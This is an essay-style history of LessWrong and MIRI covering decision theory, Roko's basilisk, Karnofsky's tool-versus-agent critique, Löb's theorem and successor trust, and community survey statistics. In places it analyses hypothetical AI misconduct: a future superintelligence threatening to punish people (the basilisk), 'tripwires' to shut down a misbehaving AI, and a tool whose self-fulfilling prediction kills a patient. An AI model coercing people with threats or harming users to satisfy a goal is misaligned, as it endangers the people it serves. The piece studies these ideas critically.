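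Yudkowsky thought a theory of rational choice had failed if people who followed it reliably ended up with $1,000 while others became millionaires. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people. LessWrong users largely agreed with Yudkowsky. In the site's 2013 survey, 1,036 respondents said they would take one box and 119 said they would take both. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 31% chose two boxes, 21% chose one, and the rest gave other answers.

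One-boxers can't simply adopt evidential decision theory, though, because it seems to go wrong elsewhere. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking would then be bad news about one's genes, so an evidential decision theorist apparently shouldn't smoke, even though abstaining prevents nothing. (Some defenders answer that a person who notices the desire has already had the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it.)

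### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky worked out timeless decision theory around 2005 and described it in detail in 2009 and 2010. He wanted a theory that recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Its followers treat a decision as the output of a computation, and choose as if they were setting that output everywhere the computation runs. An accurate predictor has in effect run the player's computation in advance, so choosing one box also settles the prediction. The gene in the smoking problem doesn't depend on that computation, so the theory gives no reason to give up smoking.

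This is less exotic for software than for people, since anyone can copy a program. Suppose two copies of an AI must each choose between taking $1 and having an experimenter give the other copy $10. Each copy gets $1 more by taking the $1, whatever the other does, so two causal decision theorists both take it and get $1 each. Two timeless decision theorists realise that their choices will match, so both choose the $10 for the other copy and get $10 each.

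Another reason concerned self-improving AI. An AI that used causal decision theory and expected to meet Newcomb's predictor next week would benefit from rewriting itself today as a one-boxer. Its designers would then have to work out how it would make decisions after the change.

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. In an example that motivated it, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 after tails. A player who has just seen tails seems to have nothing to gain by paying. But a player who had chosen a policy before the toss would have compared nothing with:

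0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

An updateless player sticks to the policy that looked best before the evidence came in, and pays.

Neither theory was complete. Both require working out what would happen if a computation gave a different output from the one it gives, which is like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. Nobody had a general way to do this. The institute held a workshop on the subject in March 2010, and a mailing list that grew out of it produced much of the later progress, mostly from people who did not work at the institute.

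### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko combined these ideas in a post about a possible threat. He imagined a mostly benevolent future superintelligence that would save many lives if it existed sooner. It might therefore commit to punishing anyone who had known it was possible but had not worked hard to create it, or simulated copies of them if they had died. Timeless decision theory supposedly let the threat work backwards in time, since people in 2010 could predict the punishment and act on the prediction. Only people who had heard the argument were in danger, so reading the post exposed them to the threat. Roko meant this as an argument against building such an AI.

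Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted his post, and banned discussion of it for five years. Roko had mentioned that someone had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky did not want others to have them. He also worried that somebody might find a version that worked. The ban made the post far more famous, and outsiders often assumed that members believed the argument, though the essayist Gwern replied that very few did.

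The main flaw is that once the AI exists, punishing anyone uses up resources and cannot make it exist any sooner. Newcomb's predictor affects the player's choice because it has an accurate model of the player. For the threat to work, people in 2010 would have needed a similarly accurate model of a superintelligence that nobody had designed, including whether it would really carry out the punishment, and they had no such model. Someone who ignores such threats also gives an AI no reason to make them.

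### Karnofsky's critique

Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities, for its opinion of the institute. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, had already written on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. On 11 May 2012, he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the institute (Karnofsky, 2012). He made three objections to the institute's arguments and several more to the organisation itself.

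Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built a superintelligence and written a formal argument that the machine's goals were friendly, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster at more than 90%. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where, even after decades of practice, researchers prove that a system is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Karnofsky added that an AI with the right goals might still have a wrong model of the world. His underlying worry was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

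Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car and isn't designed to trick anyone into taking a particular road. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do best on some measure, but a tool explains the result to a user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. People could also use a powerful tool to study friendly AI, which might make all the earlier theory obsolete. If so, the institute was increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

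He anticipated some objections. One was that people might build agents to gain power over others, but he thought anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of friendliness. Another was that a tool might need to take actions to collect data, but he thought it could work from a fixed set of data and show the user what other data would help.

Third, he thought the institute's scenario required a sudden jump from ordinary software to an AI that surpassed people at everything. If specialised programs improved steadily instead, they might change the world so much that work done in 2012 would be useless. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn had suggested developing "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving AI, but admitted that it was hard to judge their value so far in advance. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet. He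 thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or nearly so.

His doubts about the organisation were just as serious. It had few impressive endorsements, and he suspected that even Thiel and Kurzweil disagreed with its specific views. Its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that would show it. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but remarked that good essays on basketball don't prove that the writer can play. He also thought that people who consider themselves more rational than their critics will learn less from criticism. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's budget.

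Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument, and noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky did too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

### The replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with much of it, particularly about past management. He reported that two former employees had committed the theft, the institute had won court judgments against both, and several people now checked the accounts. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that he had solved most management problems by reading experts' recommendations and following them. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky added that he had known he could not run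 the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded.

One reader found this more worrying than reassuring, reasoning that if the staff had missed the basic books on running a nonprofit, they might also have missed the basics in their disagreements with mainstream AI researchers. The inference is reasonable, although bookkeeping has little to do with understanding how an AI might fail.

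Muehlhauser also argued that the case for the institute's work did not depend on a sudden jump in machine intelligence. He expected machines to do most tasks eventually, because they are easy to copy and improve. They would not automatically do what people want, and he argued that making them do so could take decades. He thought building AI only as a tool was not a lasting solution, because even if the first six teams did that, the seventh could still build an agent.

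Yudkowsky replied to the objection about tools by arguing that Google Maps is safe partly because the problem is simple and a driver can see whether a route makes sense. A machine that can plan anything has far too many possible plans to examine them all, so its answers depend on how it searches as well as on what it is looking for. People also couldn't check those answers. The true explanation for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, would be a tree of billions of positions.

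Asking a machine for plans that people understand, or for accurate predictions, causes new problems. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient gives up hope and dies, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent.

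He also disputed that software gives advice by default. Cars adjust their own stability control and trading programs buy shares in microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. On the 90% chance of disaster, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 capable people would miss something. He wrote that a proof that an AI's goals stay stable was never supposed to guarantee safety, but that trying to build a safe AI without any proofs was certain to fail.

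Karnofsky was not persuaded. He argued that if the institute's mission was now to reduce AI risk in any way it could, donors had no specific results to judge it by, so they needed stronger evidence that its people were exceptional. He later changed his mind about the institute's value, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, gave it $7.7 million.

### Tools that turned into agents

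Early chatbots built on language models were close to what Karnofsky had described. They produced text, and a person decided what to do with it. Developers then put the same models in a loop, where a program runs the model's output as a command, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next command. This takes very little code. Karnofsky was therefore right that calculating and acting can be separated, but that also means anyone with a tool can easily turn it into an agent.

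A systems administrator had predicted this in the comments in 2012. When one of his programs answered questions reliably, he let it act on the answers so that it would stop interrupting him, and he called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression". Users today mostly let models act for the same reason, because checking every step is slow. METR's 2026 tests measure how long a task a model can finish without help. Convenience was enough reason to build agents, though some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build them to gain power quickly and outrace other teams.

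Karnofsky had also expected a tool to show people its reasoning clearly. Current models calculate with billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in full, so Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue applies to them even when they only answer questions. But Yudkowsky had pictured programmers choosing a goal and writing it as mathematics. Karnofsky came closer to how developers work now when he guessed that they would judge an AI's intelligence by whether its actions seemed good to them, so that some friendliness would come with ability. Companies do train models on people's ratings of their answers, though an answer can seem good to the person rating it and still be wrong.

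### A new name and a turn to mathematics

Singularity University, which runs courses on new technologies, had offered to buy the Summit in late 2011, months before Karnofsky's post. The sale closed in December 2012, and most of the money went into a fund for friendly AI researchers. The institute also agreed to change its name, because people confused the two organisations. On 30 January 2013, MIRI (2013) announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had deliberately chosen a vague name because researchers had said they would feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or partisan.

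In April, MIRI (2013) explained that it would do less outreach and concentrate on mathematics, because research groups at Oxford and Cambridge had started talking to the public about AI risk and MIRI could not match their prestige. The staff divided friendly AI into philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state clearly, and mathematics problems, which an outsider could understand and work on without caring about AI. Muehlhauser (2013) proudly reported in *MIRI's April newsletter* that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of the first result within hours. Concentrating on mathematics was a sensible way to get the feedback that Karnofsky had said was missing. It also meant that the institute chose its problems partly because they were easy to state, and such problems are not necessarily the important ones.

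That first result came from a week-long workshop in November 2012 with four participants, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, according to an announcement by MIRI (2013). In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language cannot define its own truth, because it could then express "this sentence is false". The group replaced truth with probability. If the system gives a probability of 30% to the sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below 50%", the sentence is true, and if it gives 70%, the sentence is false. The system avoids a contradiction by giving exactly 50% and remaining uncertain whether its own figure is 50% or very slightly less.

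MIRI ran five more workshops in 2013 for 35 researchers, of whom 15 had doctorates and three were professors. By its own estimate, it published as much friendly AI research that year as in the previous twelve years. At the end of the year, it still had only one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, and four other staff. Good researchers told Muehlhauser that the work was not formal enough, or that understanding it took more effort than they were willing to make.

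In October, Karnofsky discussed strategy with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, also took part. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says his next task is to describe a batch of open problems as fast as possible, perhaps on Facebook. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) kept to the same course of less outreach and more technical work.

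### Trusting a successor

The problem MIRI most often used as an example was how an AI could trust a new version of itself. Its difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a consistent proof system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" for some statement X, it can also prove X. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts this in terms of trust, since a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove it.

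Choosing "0 = 1" as X shows how restrictive this is. A system that could prove "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would be able to prove that 0 = 1, and so would be worthless. Now consider an AI that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe:

1. The AI wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, but thinks faster.
2. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it is building the successor to find actions that it could not find itself.
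3. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whenever the system proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including the deadly ones.
5. So an AI with a reliable proof system can't prove the guarantee, and its own rule stops it from building the successor.

The AI could give its successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor would have to do the same, and after enough generations the proof system would be too weak to reason with. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for designs that approve very similar successors, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

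MIRI argued that a self-improving AI would need such proofs, even though people get by without them, because it could rewrite itself an enormous number of times. If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive them all is about 37%. Ordinary good judgement has a much higher error rate than one in a billion. The argument depends on the errors being independent and permanent. An AI that could notice and repair a bad change would need much less certainty about each one.

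Löb's theorem also caused trouble for decisions. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns of "spurious proofs". Suppose an AI is offered $5 or $10 and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice leads to. Let X be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If the AI found a proof of X, it would take the $5. Both halves of X would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The AI can follow this reasoning and prove "if I can prove X, then X is true". By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove X, so it takes the $5.

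The same theorem can also be useful. At the workshops, Patrick LaVictoire and others studied programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs do cooperate, although it might seem that they would wait for each other forever. They can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, this means they can prove that both cooperate, so both do.

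*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests avoiding the trust problem by forbidding the second machine to act, so that it only finds proofs for the first one to check. This resembles Karnofsky's tool. Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about such approval for agents that use versions of updateless decision theory.

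AI companies have gone ahead without a solution. They test each new model and release it if the results are good enough, though no one has proved that any of these models is safe. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Löb's theorem to language models that improve themselves, and requires only that a model trust its successor approximately and for a limited time. On that account, the theorem limits self-improvement without preventing it. In 2013, a commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* had suggested that whoever managed to build an AI might solve the problem as a side effect of other work. The commenter still thought the problem was worth studying, because so few problems in friendly AI were clear enough for anyone to tell whether a proof had worked.

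## What members believed, and why the subjects went together

MIRI's mathematics workshops involved a few dozen people, and most LessWrong readers never worked on AI. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, 42 of the 1,503 respondents gave AI as their profession. The site's surveys are the best record of what everyone else thought, and they can be used to check whether people who accepted one of the community's unusual ideas tended to accept the others.

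### Who answered

Scott Alexander ran five surveys between 2009 and 2014. Anyone who considered themselves a LessWronger could answer, including people who only read the site. Alexander's invitation to the last one, *2014 Less Wrong Census/Survey* (2014), promised a main section of ten to fifteen minutes, a long optional section and a chance to win money. By tradition, people who commented to say they had taken the survey got karma.

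| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| Men | 96% | 89% | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| Average age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Students | not reported | 43% | 41% | 40% | 37% |
| Atheists | 85% | 83% | 83% | 79% | 80% |
| Consequentialists | 73% | 62% | 62% | 64% | 60% |
| Libertarians | 45% | 32% | 30% | 27% | 25% |

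(Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. The 2009 figures for religion, ethics and politics count only people who gave a usable answer.)

The typical respondent was a white man in his twenties who was a student or worked with computers. The average age barely changed in five years, probably because of turnover, since only about 40% of the 2013 respondents had taken an earlier survey. The libertarian share kept falling, and by 2014 two thirds of respondents called themselves liberals or social democrats. A member who analysed the 2011 data guessed that the early libertarians had come from Hanson's blog and that later readers were less often American.

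People chose whether to take the survey, so the respondents are not a representative sample of the community. Alexander knew people whose lives revolved around LessWrong but who never took the survey, some because they went to meetups or used the chat channel and rarely looked at the site. In 2012, another member counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents that year had ever commented. Some of the 1,390 accounts were no longer active, but the survey probably missed many regulars. Yet about half of the respondents in 2012 and 2014 had never written anything on the site.

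Alexander was reassured that most of the 2011 averages were within a couple of points of those from 2009, although the sample was more than six times larger. This makes it unlikely that the 2009 results were due to a small sample. It doesn't show that people who didn't take the surveys would have answered similarly, because both surveys may have attracted the same kind of volunteer.

Some answers were also careless. In all five surveys, respondents gave a higher average probability to God existing than to anything supernatural existing (8.3% and 6.7% in 2014), though God is an example of the supernatural. A few people may have reasoned that a god who never intervenes doesn't count as a supernatural event. Others typed 0.99 when they meant 99%, and one respondent, annoyed that Alexander had not said how precise to be, rounded everything below half a percent to zero. Differences of a point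 or two between averages therefore mean little.

### Which catastrophe members expected

Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Respondents could pick only one.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 15.8% |
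| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

About one respondent in seven chose AI, although the site's founder had spent a decade warning about it. Engineered pandemics came first every year. In 2012, engineered and natural pandemics together drew 31% of respondents, more than twice the figure for AI. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom had ranked in 2002 as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, came last or nearly last.

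The wording probably made AI look less important to members than it was. Someone who gave an engineered pandemic a 10% chance and AI a 9% chance was counted as choosing pandemics, just like someone who chose pandemics and thought superhuman AI was nonsense. The date limit also mattered, because a member who expected superhuman AI in 2110 and was sure it would kill everybody had to choose another answer. In 2014, half of the respondents who gave a date for the Singularity put it in 2090 or later.

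The threshold of 90% dead also differs from Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. A commenter on the 2012 results noted that humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 95% of people, while one that killed 5% might permanently prevent people from settling space. AI was the community's standard example of a disaster with no recovery, so it would probably have received more votes if the question had been about permanent loss.

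In the comments on the *2014 Survey Results*, one member complained that pandemics had ranked as the top risk for three years in a row while the community had done almost nothing about them. Another replied that the United States alone spent around $6 billion a year on biosecurity, so a typical member could contribute more by working on a risk that others ignored. Members' donations followed that logic. In 2014, respondents gave an average of $512 to MIRI and CFAR, and $63 to all other charities working on existential risk. In 2013, the averages were $307 and $6. A few donors gave nearly all of this money.

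Support for work on friendly AI was also much broader than the vote suggests. In 2014, respondents rated MIRI's mission an average of 3.9 on a scale of 1 to 5, and its effectiveness 3.2. So most members thought somebody should be working on friendly AI, but fewer were impressed by MIRI, and only a minority considered AI the most likely thing to kill them.

More involved members were more likely to belong to the minority who named unfriendly AI as the main danger. They also expected the Singularity sooner and thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe. These findings come from a comment on the *2011 Survey Results*, in which a member combined karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences people had read into one measure of involvement, then compared it with the other answers of 822 respondents.

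### The Singularity recedes

| | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2067 | 58 |
| 2011 | 2080 | 69 |
| 2013 | 2089 | 76 |
| 2014 | 2090 | 76 |

The median is the only useful average here because extreme answers distort the mean. In 2009, one answer of 100,000 AD raised the mean to 9,899, and in 2013, people who filled the answer box with nines raised it to 167 billion.

In five years, the expected date became 23 years later. The surveys mostly reached different people each time, so this doesn't show that individual members changed their minds. The committed transhumanists of 2009 were a shrinking share of the sample, and the 2011 analysis suggests that newcomers would have given later dates. Alexander also wondered whether an earlier question that mentioned 2100 had anchored people's guesses. In 2011 he changed the order of the questions after the first 104 responses and found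 no significant difference.

The figures also leave out many sceptics. In 2014, 326 people gave no date, and in 2011 less involved members were more likely to leave the question blank. If everyone who skipped it in 2014 thought the Singularity would never happen, the median for the whole sample would fall between 2090 and 2150.

Members therefore expected the Singularity much later than Vinge, who had said he would be surprised if it came after 2030. Their estimates were probably too late. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That milestone comes before the Singularity, but progress would have to slow enormously afterwards for the 2014 median to be right.

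### Did the beliefs form a package?

Alexander's "Agrees with the Sequences Factor" included many-worlds, cryonics, MIRI's mission, extreme life extension and the idea that the world might be a simulation. He asked someone who knew statistics to analyse the factor properly.

Correlations are hard to picture, so the table below converts some from 2014. The last column takes people who scored above the median on one question and gives the share who would also be above the median on the other. With no connection, it would be 50%. If both sets of answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of r would give:

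share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Real answers were more lopsided than that, so the shares are approximate.

| Pair of answers | Correlation | Share above both medians |
|---|---|---|
| Cryonics will work, and someone alive now will reach 1,000 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Someone alive now will reach 1,000, and support for MIRI's mission | 0.29 | 59% |
| Many-worlds is true, and support for MIRI's mission | 0.26 | 58% |
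| Cryonics will work, and support for MIRI's mission | 0.22 | 57% |
| Cryonics will work, and many-worlds is true | 0.20 | 56% |
| Support for feminism, and support for social justice | 0.67 | 73% |

Only the link between cryonics and long life is strong, and it is the least surprising, because both depend on extraordinarily good future medicine. It might have been stronger if both questions had made the same assumption. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*, respondents had to estimate the chance of revival assuming that no global catastrophe destroyed civilisation first. The question about living to 1,000 seems to have had no such condition, so someone who expected a catastrophe might give a low figure even if they were optimistic about medicine.

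Knowing that someone believed in cryonics helped very little in guessing what they thought of MIRI. A guess based on it would be right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A comparison with politics gives a sense of how loose the package was. The five beliefs Alexander listed (cryonics, life to 1,000, many-worlds, simulation and MIRI's mission) make ten pairs, with an average correlation of 0.25. Respondents also rated feminism, social justice, higher taxes, the minimum wage and a basic income, and the average correlation among those ten pairs was 0.41. If n opinions have an average correlation of r, adding them up into a single scale captures this share of all the variation in the answers:

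share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The share would be 20% for five unrelated opinions. It is 40% for the transhumanist beliefs and 53% for the political ones. So there was a common factor, as Alexander thought, but members' views on cryonics and AI were less closely correlated than their views on tax and feminism, even though the site discouraged political arguments because they make people think in teams.

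Belief in global catastrophic risk seemed to go with less support for MIRI's mission (a correlation of −0.17), less belief in life extension (−0.13) and less belief in many-worlds (−0.11). This puzzled Alexander, since it would be strange for the people who most expected a catastrophe to be the least interested in preventing one.

The likely explanation is a misleading label. In 2011, Alexander reported a median of 80% for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* uses almost the same wording and also reports a median of 80%. The 2014 results list a median of 80% under "P Global Catastrophic Risk", which, read literally, would mean that members had gone from expecting survival to expecting disaster, and then back again within two years. The column much more likely recorded the chance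 of avoiding a catastrophe, and the organiser of a later survey has since mentioned that the question's title used to conflict with its wording. On that reading, people who supported MIRI thought catastrophe slightly more likely than others did, which agrees with the 2011 analysis of involved members.

### Common ancestry

LessWrong's members held very different beliefs from the general public, few of whom give cryonics a 10% chance or have an opinion on friendly AI. Members also differed from each other, and among them these beliefs were only loosely correlated. Any explanation of why the subjects went together has to account for both facts.

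The simplest explanation for why these subjects went together is that the extropians had already combined cryonics, uploading and superhuman AI. Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Finney all came from the extropian mailing list, and when they started a blog about bias, they used these subjects as examples. If other people had founded a site about reasoning, its members might have discussed nutrition or criminal justice instead.

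This explains why the subjects came up, but not why newcomers kept accepting them. The share of respondents who had been around since Overcoming Bias fell from 27.7% in 2011 to 14% in 2014. If the combination had survived mainly as a habit of that founding generation, it should have faded as their share shrank. But over the same period the average estimate for cryonics went from 21.1% to 22.3%, and the estimate that someone alive would reach 1,000 went from 23.6% to 24.6%. The correlation between cryonics and many-worlds rose from 0.12 in 2013 to 0.20 in 2014. One year's change is weak evidence, but the correlation should have fallen if the habit was fading.

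The belief in many-worlds is also hard to explain by the extropians' influence. It has no obvious place among their causes, and it reached LessWrong through Yudkowsky's 2008 essays on physics.

### Recruitment of similar people

Perhaps LessWrong didn't persuade anybody of much, and mainly attracted people who already liked these subjects. Young male programmers who read science fiction and argue about religion online are a fairly specific group. In the 2011 and 2013 surveys, the blog that had referred the most respondents to LessWrong was Common Sense Atheism, run by Luke Muehlhauser, who later became director of the Singularity Institute.

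Beliefs varied with sex and age. In 2012, men gave an average chance of 24.3% that someone then alive would live to 1,000, while women gave 10.5%. Men and women gave nearly the same probability that God exists, so women were not more credulous or sceptical in general. Younger respondents were more optimistic. In 2014, respondents over 26 gave cryonics a median chance of 7%, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's calculation, compared with 10% for all respondents.

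There is some evidence that people already held their opinions when they joined. In the 2013 survey data, time in the community had no notable correlation with any belief, and the analysts concluded that being on LessWrong failed to change people's views. But in the 2009, 2011 and 2012 surveys, people who had been around longer were more likely to believe in many-worlds. This could have happened without anyone being persuaded, if readers who found the physics essays absurd left and those who liked them stayed. Separating persuasion from departure would require tracking the same people for several years, and Alexander's published results do not include such tracking.

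Age and sex can't explain much of the pattern among members, however. If age were the only reason that cryonics and life extension went together, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with age:

−0.165 × −0.128 = 0.02

The real figure was 0.48. Sex is no better an explanation, since only about a tenth of respondents were women and the gap between the sexes accounts for about 2% of the variation in the life-extension answers. The survey did not directly measure whatever similarity mattered. It could plausibly have been a taste for science fiction or a willingness to hold opinions that sound ridiculous to other people.

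Recruitment also makes the members' beliefs look less connected than they were. Suppose some people joined because they cared about AI, others because they wanted to be frozen, and others because they liked probability puzzles. Each would have one strong interest and no particular reason to have the others. Correlations between these interests could then be low within the group even if, in the whole population, people who take cryonics seriously are hundreds of times more likely than average to take superhuman AI seriously.

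### Shared premises

Members would mostly have said that the subjects belong together because they rest on the same three assumptions. The first is that a mind is something a physical brain does, so freezing might preserve it, a computer might run it, and engineers might build a different one that is far more capable. The second is that technology can eventually do anything physics allows. The third is that people should act on expected value, even when the outcome is unlikely or sounds silly.

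Anyone who accepts all three has a reason to look at cryonics and friendly AI, and will find the usual objections weak. Someone who thinks a brain is a machine, for example, won't be persuaded by "It's unnatural." Belief in the supernatural went with slightly less belief in many-worlds (−0.13) and slightly less support for MIRI (−0.12), as we would expect from this account.

Those correlations are tiny, but that is a weak objection. When four fifths of a group are atheists, nearly everyone in it agrees that minds are physical. An assumption shared that widely can't explain why one member signs up for cryonics and another doesn't. It can only explain how the group differs from outsiders.

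A better objection is that many outsiders share the assumptions but not the conclusions. Plenty of neuroscientists think the mind is physical and have no interest in being frozen. The assumptions imply that revival is possible in principle, but people still disagree about whether today's methods preserve enough of the brain and whether the cryonics company will last. Likewise, someone can be certain that machines could think and still expect the first one to be 500 years away.

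Members also did not reliably follow expected value. In the 2012 survey, Alexander asked a question that Yudkowsky had made notorious on Overcoming Bias, whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. The dust specks add up to more harm, so Yudkowsky thought people should choose the torture. But 435 respondents chose the specks and 261 chose the torture. In 2009, 71 of 124 people said they would refuse to pay in the coin-toss problem that motivated updateless decision theory, although a policy of paying has the higher expected value.

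Accepting many-worlds and the simulation argument also requires something that isn't on the list, the habit of trusting long chains of reasoning. Neither idea has much to do with what technology can do, and neither implies any course of action. Like cryonics and friendly AI, each rests on reasoning that leads far from everyday experience, with no experiment to confirm the conclusion. People who trust such reasoning will tend to accept more of these ideas than people who don't, which explains the modest correlations between members' beliefs better than any particular belief about minds does. Yudkowsky had deliberately taught this habit in the physics essays and elsewhere.

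### Ideology

In 2024, two critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, argued that seven movements form one "TESCREAL bundle": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a movement that hopes to spread intelligence through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent British eugenicist, and on their account the later movements kept his interest in ranking people by intelligence and improving the species.

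*Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro, adopts this history and adds a claim about whose suffering counts. It argues that if only everyone's extinction is a true catastrophe, then harm to one group never qualifies, however severe. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about surveillance by saying that once everyone is extinct, the other issues no longer matter. They also used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race.

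That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of AI ethics covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper about a racist algorithm would nearly always end up under ethics. But a field that divides its work this way can still leave one half with far less attention and money, which is the study's main complaint.

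The case has real support for the early community. The people and organisations overlapped, as the history of the extropian list shows. Members cared a great deal about intelligence, and the survey regularly asked for IQ and test scores. It also asked for opinions on "human biodiversity", a name supporters use for the claim that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. The average rating in 2014 was 2.9 out of 5, which is close to neutral. Most liberal groups would presumably have been hostile.

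But if ideas about race and heredity held the package together, people who liked "human biodiversity" should also have liked cryonics and MIRI. No such correlation appears in the long list that Alexander published for 2014. Views on human biodiversity correlated instead with ordinary politics, at −0.36 with support for feminism and −0.26 with support for immigration. Gebru and Torres could answer that their argument concerns where the ideas came from and whom they leave out, not the private opinions of blog readers. That is fair, but then their argument doesn't explain why particular people held these beliefs together. An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true, since several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists and their statistical methods still work.

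Others object to treating the seven as one movement. Ozy Brennan, who processed much of the data for the 2013 and 2014 surveys, has argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat separate and often conflicting philosophies as one. Oliver Habryka, who later relaunched LessWrong, has said he never met a cosmist. The surveys partly support this objection. In 2014, only 28% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, and 13% took part in that movement.

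### A secular religion

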